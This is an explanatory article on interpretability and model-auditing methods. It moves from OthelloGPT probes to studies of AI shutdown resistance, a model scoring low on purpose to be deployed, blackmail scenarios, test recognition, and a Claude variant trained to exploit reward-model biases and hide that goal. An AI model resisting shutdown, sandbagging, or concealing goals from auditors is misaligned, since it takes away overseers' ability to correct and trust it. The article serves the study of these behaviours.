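Nanda's instinct was to check more neurons first. But he was late for work, and the hunch would matter a lot if true, so he went straight to training a linear probe. He had never trained one and guessed most of the settings. He trained one probe on black's turns and another on white's, which was easier to code than relabelling the discs. Within each player's turns, *t* is constant, so colour matches ownership.

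Both probes were nearly perfect. The one trained on black's turns also worked fairly well on white's once he swapped its answers, as the hunch predicted. He had excluded the first and last five moves of each game, which made the task somewhat easier than Li's. It was still a good test, because the published results gave him reason to expect it to fail.

He also tried editing the board. If *d* is a probe's direction for whose disc is on a square, scaled to length one, then *r* · *d* measures how far the residual stream *r* points that way. Nanda reversed this number and multiplied it by a chosen strength *s*:

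*r*′ = *r* − (1 + *s*)(*r* · *d*)*d*

His first attempt, after layer 4 with *s* = 1, worked pretty well. In later attempts he had to adjust the strength or make the edit a layer earlier, and changing two discs at once had a weaker effect. He considers these edits the weakest part of the project. They were the first few he tried rather than the best of many. But adjusting the settings for each case gave him several chances to succeed, and a handful of positions is too few to show how often the method fails.

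Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reported the systematic tests in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Andrew Lee ran all the paper's experiments. He trained one probe per layer on full games and tested the probes on 1,000 new games.

| Probe | Highest accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
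| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

They tested the edits on 1,000 test positions, adding the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer. They counted as errors both the illegal moves the model predicted and the legal moves it missed. With no edit, the model averaged 2.72 errors on the altered board. Li's more complicated method reduced this to 0.12, and adding the direction reduced it to 0.10.

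The paper also found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which Nanda had missed. But the model's representation of the board does not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the full board does, and this becomes more common towards the end. The model may have shortcuts for nearly full boards. Editing the represented board still works late in the game, so any shortcuts don't replace it entirely.

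### Two false trails

Once Nanda had a working probe, he could compare its directions with the vectors that neurons write to the residual stream. He graphed the most active neurons in layer 4, and each appeared to record that a particular square was blank. He was excited and put the graph in a draft of his post.

Then he realised that the model shouldn't need these neurons. A square outside the centre is blank if nobody has played there, so a single attention layer can compute this from the list of moves. The more mundane explanation was that his "blank" directions overlapped with the ones that raise a move's logit. Only a blank square can be a legal move, and he had trained the probe after layer 6, when the model had already done much of the computation for choosing moves. The neurons matched the logit directions even more closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means that two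 directions are identical). Nanda and colleagues later confirmed that blankness is easy to compute, finding that a probe could tell blank squares from occupied ones with 98.9 percent accuracy after only the attention part of the first layer.

The other false trail was his account of neuron L5N1393. Its input weights seemed to confirm that it detected a blank C0, an opponent's disc on D1 and the player's own disc on E2. But its output also slightly raised the logit for D1, which made no sense if D1 was occupied.

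Nanda therefore plotted two histograms of the neuron's activation, one for moves with the pattern and one for moves without it. Nearly all the high activations occurred with the pattern, but so did many negative ones. The pattern seemed necessary but not sufficient for a high activation, and he did not find the missing condition. He could not have learned that the pattern was insufficient from the top 30 moves. Even so, his incomplete account had led him to a correct hunch about the whole model.

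### How the finding has held up

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) supports the hunch. It compared probes with a simple baseline that uses who placed each disc but ignores all later flips. The baseline identified 80 percent of squares correctly and the linear black/white probe 74 percent, so the probe's score was no evidence that the model tracked flips. With "mine" and "theirs" as labels, the baseline scored 81 percent and the linear probe 99 percent.

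In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) checked whether the model keeps a second copy of the board. They removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new linear probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 percent, no better than chance. The directions may have more structure than Nanda's description suggests. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) rebuilt them from one set of vectors for squares and another for ownership, though they don't claim that the model works this way.

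Researchers know less about how the model computes the board. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) tests rules for finding discs along a line that need flipping before the line reaches one of the other player's discs. Singh and colleagues think layers 0 to 4 build the board in a distributed way, and neurons in layers 5 and 6 then detect patterns that make a move legal. They could describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 fairly well with short rules. One of their example patterns is the diagonal that Nanda found in L5N1393.

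They also switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. For squares outside the central four-by-four block, the move's probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.76 percent when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons clearly matter for the patterns in their descriptions, but the model can usually find the move without them.

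Other studies suggest that the model's board is less complete than a real one. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained their own Othello model and found that it represents a square less accurately when that square doesn't affect the next legal moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that models that almost always play legal moves don't rely on the board when fine-tuned on new tasks. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that Li's model gives illegal moves little probability for most of the game, but as much as 7.1 percent near the end. These results weaken the broad claim that the model has learned Othello's "world", but they don't contradict the hunch, which concerned how the model labels the discs.

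### Luck, experience and a less fruitful attempt

Nanda thinks he was lucky that the project was so fruitful, and he warns against generalising from one example. Experience helped him decide which details to ignore, and he isn't sure that beginners should work this fast. Othello was also a convenient subject because a short program can compute the true board and check a guess against thousands of moves, which is much harder to do for a guess about sarcasm in ordinary text.

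In an online exchange, a commenter told Nanda about a less successful exploration. The commenter had multiplied weights together and graphed the results without any theory of how the network performed its task. Some of the graphs looked interesting, but the commenter didn't know what to do with them or what to ask next.

Nanda replied that people should try to form hypotheses, but that this is much easier once they know something about the problem. He considers it valid, though harder, to start without a hypothesis, apply standard tools, and form one from the results. His Othello project began in much the same way, but he already had a view about how transformers store information, and he soon set himself the small, answerable question of why C0 had become illegal. He then used each result to decide where to look next, moving from the layers to a few neurons and finally to the boards on which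 one neuron was active.

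## Talking to a chat model before measuring it

A chat model can be easier to explore than an Othello model, because many chat models write out their reasoning in English before they act. The project Nanda cites for his advice to talk to the model first began with this text. Palisade Research, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, had reported that some models resist shutdown in a simulated environment. In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why, and published their answer as Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*

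### What the reasoning suggested

In Palisade's environment, a model works through a series of maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, it receives a message that the next request will trigger a shutdown. If it makes that request, it loses the chance to finish its task.

The DeepMind team rebuilt this environment from Palisade's released transcripts and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem straight away. Hesitating and then complying counted as a failure, whereas Palisade had counted only successful resistance as one. By DeepMind's stricter measure, Gemini complied in 7 percent of runs. When told in the instructions that a shutdown message might appear and that it must comply, it did so in 84 percent.

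The researchers then read the transcripts of the remaining failures. In each one, Gemini wrote that it needed a way to complete the maths task, or at least to avoid losing its progress. It also often wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. To count how often, the team had Gemini classify the transcripts and checked a sample by hand. This possibility came up in 33 percent of failures without the warning and 89 percent of failures with it. Because the warning had made failures much rarer, the number of runs in which it came up still fell, from roughly 300 to 140.

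One of the researchers later compared the situation to an escape room. A player who is told that picking up the key will end the game early may assume the real puzzle is how to get the key without ending the game.

The team suspected that Gemini had two instructions from the same user and no clear indication of which took priority. If so, a clearer instruction should remove the behaviour. They rewrote the opening message to say that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else. They also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it sometimes did nothing, treating that as the way to accept a shutdown.

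| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown message may appear and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence, with instructions on how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Each row is based on 1,000 runs. The team had adjusted the wording while watching Gemini, so it might have worked only on that model. They therefore tried the last three versions on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, 500 times each, and both models always complied.

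Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does. The team did not rule out a mild preference for survival, but argued that the environment is too sensitive to wording to measure one. They still consider the behaviour a legitimate concern, since an agent that misreads its instructions can do unintended harm.

The threat of replacement, meant to be the hardest test, is weaker than it looks because models may recognise the situation as contrived, as the team acknowledges. A model that doesn't believe the threat has no reason to react to it.

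### Why changing the prompt is a test

A conversation shows one outcome under one prompt. Chat models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt may lead to different behaviour next time. Even if the same prompt always led to the same behaviour, a reader couldn't tell which part of it caused the behaviour without seeing whether other wording makes that behaviour more or less likely.

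Running two prompts that differ in one detail supplies the missing comparison. The effect of the warning on Gemini is

P(complies | warning) − P(complies | no warning) = 0.84 − 0.07 = 0.77

With 1,000 runs of each version, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 3 percentage points, so luck can't explain the difference. Everything else stayed the same, so the warning must have caused the rise. Nanda used the same logic when he changed one move in an Othello game or one token in a neuron's input.

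A test like this shows that an edit mattered but not why. DeepMind's clearer message changed both the order of priority and the explanation of how to comply, so we can't attribute the rise from 84 to 100 percent to either change alone. The variant in the last row of the table helps explain the result because it keeps the original instructions and removes the conflict by moving the shutdown to after the task.

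Changing one detail at a time can also miss causes that overlap. *Why Did My Model Do That?* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026), a later project that Nanda co-advised, gives an example. The researchers asked the open model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's pitch to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65 percent of runs, Kimi added its concerns to the email. The rate fell to zero when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, and to 35 percent when they removed only the ethically charged content. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference on its own, but it lowered the rate noticeably once they had removed several other motives.

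### What zero failures can show

If a behaviour has a true rate of *p*, the chance of never seeing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs in which the behaviour never appeared | Its true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
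| 300 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a model shows no failures in *n* runs, 3/*n* is a good approximation of the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate, provided *n* is more than about 20. Someone who chats with a model ten times and sees nothing wrong has learned very little about behaviour that occurs in one conversation out of ten. DeepMind's results are much stronger, but a failure rate of 0.3 percent would still mean 3,000 failures in a million runs. The team says failures might appear with enough samples.

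The formula also covers only the prompt that the researcher ran. A researcher can't be sure from a thousand runs of one message how the model will respond to a differently worded one. Gemini's jump from 7 to 84 percent shows how much wording can matter.

A single occurrence proves that a behaviour is possible, but not that it is common. One case in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 percent. The problem is worse if the researcher keeps chatting until something striking happens. A behaviour with a true rate of 1 percent has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 conversations. A screenshot of that conversation doesn't show the other 99.

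### Palisade's reply

Palisade ran its own tests with clearer instructions and got more mixed results. Thorstad (2026) summarises them in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a philosophical critique of arguments that AI threatens human survival. Of the thirteen models tested, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown most often, in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when told that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task, and its rate fell to 2 percent only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

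Thorstad notes that most of the remaining resistance came from one model, and that Palisade studied a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake. DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment and found them much better than the original, but less effective than DeepMind's prompts. In February 2026 Palisade Research reported a similar pattern with a model controlling a robot: explicit instructions reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

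In an online discussion, Palisade replied that it had never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive. It agrees with Nanda that much of the cause is something like a drive to complete the task. But it disputes that telling models to give shutdown precedence solves the problem, because some models still showed some resistance when given the same instruction. Palisade also argues that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes a given behaviour, and perhaps one that produces it, so readers need to know how hard the researchers looked. It says it found the shutdown behaviour on roughly its second attempt.

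Others objected to DeepMind's interpretation. One commenter argued that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, and that a model that works this out while solving maths problems is already reasoning in the way people fear. On this view, clear instructions merely outweighed that reasoning. One of the researchers answered that wanting to finish the current task is different from wanting to survive in every situation, and that the results give no extra evidence that models want to survive in every situation. The researcher finds a model that wants to finish its task much less worrying, if developers can set its priorities in plain language.

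The experiments can't settle this argument, because both sides expect the model to follow clear instructions. A better test, suggested by a commenter, would give the model a goal through training and see whether it still follows an instruction that conflicts with that goal. The researcher expected the model to resist more in that case.

The same explanation has worked in another environment. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), also advised by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, describes a test in which the model read in a file that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 scored 50 percent or lower in about 60 percent of runs, although it could answer nearly every question correctly. This looked like self-preservation until the researchers read its reasoning. R1 kept quoting a sentence about finding out whether it could be deployed,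 and concluded that the user wanted a low score.

After the researchers removed that sentence and reworked the file, the rate fell to 6.5 percent in one version and 4.2 percent in another. For o3 it fell from 31.6 percent to zero. But they made several changes at once, including adding a note with an instruction to ignore the section on consequences, so some of the drop may come from models following that instruction.

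### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

In all these cases, the researchers got their hunch by reading the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. A chain of thought may leave out what drives the model's behavior, or include reasons that have little effect on it. Kimi cited many motives for warning investors, and the ethical content had the largest effect, though Kimi cited another motive more often.

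*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, tests how much individual sentences in a model's reasoning affect what it does. The researchers keep the reasoning up to a chosen point and have the model write the rest again many times. If a sentence matters, replacing it should change how often the model takes the action. In scenarios where models appear to blackmail someone to save themselves, sentences about self-preservation had unusually small effects, so a reader who quoted one as the motive would probably have been wrong.

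DeepMind's explanation of the shutdown behaviour is less vulnerable to this problem. The team took the idea of conflicting instructions from Gemini's reasoning, but the evidence comes from what Gemini did when the instructions changed.

A model's behaviour can also be misleading. In his December 2025 talk, Nanda said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared perfectly well behaved in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector from a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. This seemed to stop Claude from treating the situation as a test, so they could measure its behaviour again, which they could not have done through conversation.

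### Searching for a hidden goal

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used an "auditing game" to compare ways of investigating a model. They trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, instead of doing what people wanted. They taught it 52 fictional biases of these programs, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes whether or not it suited the dish. Then they trained it to hide its goal.

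Four teams tried to find the goal. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. The first three succeeded, and the fourth failed despite a long effort.

This is evidence that access helps, but not that looking at internals beats other methods, since the successful teams could also search the training data. Nanda calls the outcome a bit ambiguous because teams using interpretability came first and third and a team using black-box methods came second. Only one team was limited to conversation, so we can't infer from its failure how often such teams would fail.

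Conversation can sometimes reveal the secret if the questioner does something unusual. The researchers had trained the model to keep its secret when replying as an assistant, so they made it write the user's next message instead. Marks told VentureBeat that this simulated user sometimes revealed everything. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) puts the rate in the original study at 1.2 percent of samples. At that rate, someone who tried the trick ten times would have had an 89 percent chance of learning nothing, and would have needed about 250 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built their own copy from an open Llama model, and the trick essentially stopped working after they trained that copy not to confess. They found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited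 the biases, but they don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the goal.

AI agents now do much of this first round of questioning, at least at Anthropic, though people still have to read the results. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's audit of five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage the company. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Bowman found the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts, which often contained explicit evidence that didn't show up in the averages.

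*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 56 models with hidden behaviours. When the agent could only chat, its final list of up to ten guesses included the right one about 37 percent of the time. Its success rate rose above 50 percent when it had tools that used a second model to write many varied prompts, while tools that used the tested model's internals gave mixed results. Agents can also fixate on their early hypotheses, as beginners do. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent playing the original auditing game tended to do this and won only 13 percent of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42 percent.

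### Turning an anecdote into a claim

Nanda's rules for the next stage start with taking five minutes to list the ways a hunch could be false. For the shutdown behaviour, the alternative explanations might be that the model is trying to finish its task, is treating the situation as a puzzle or doesn't know how to comply. Each explanation suggests a prompt change that would stop the behaviour if it were right.

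He also wants researchers to record which results they predicted and which they explained afterwards. Readers can find a story to fit almost any transcript once they have seen it. DeepMind came up with the idea that the instructions conflicted after reading Gemini's reasoning, but then used it to make a prediction that could have failed, that the model would comply if the shutdown came after the task.

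Nanda asks authors to publish randomly selected examples along with their favourites, in an appendix if necessary, to guard against cherry-picking. He makes an exception for claims that something happens at least once, because one good example proves them. Palisade's original finding was partly such a claim, and its opponents mostly disputed what the examples meant.

After reading transcripts closely, researchers should count how often the patterns they notice occur. DeepMind's researchers noticed suspicion of a puzzle in Gemini's reasoning, then classified the reasoning across all the failures. Without that count, a few memorable quotations could have made the suspicion seem universal, when it appeared in only a third of failures under the original instructions.

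Nanda's last rule is to distrust exciting results, for a Bayesian reason. Most true results are dull, while a fair share of false ones are exciting, so learning that a result is exciting should lower a researcher's confidence in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 results are true, and that 10 percent of the true ones and 30 percent of the false ones are exciting. That makes 3 exciting true results and 21 exciting false ones:

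P(true | exciting) = 3 / (3 + 21) = 12.5%

A result had a 30 percent chance of being true before anyone considered how exciting it was, and an exciting result had a lower chance. A good test can raise that chance above 30 percent. If every true result passes the test and only one in ten false results does, an exciting result that passes has a 59 percent chance of being true.
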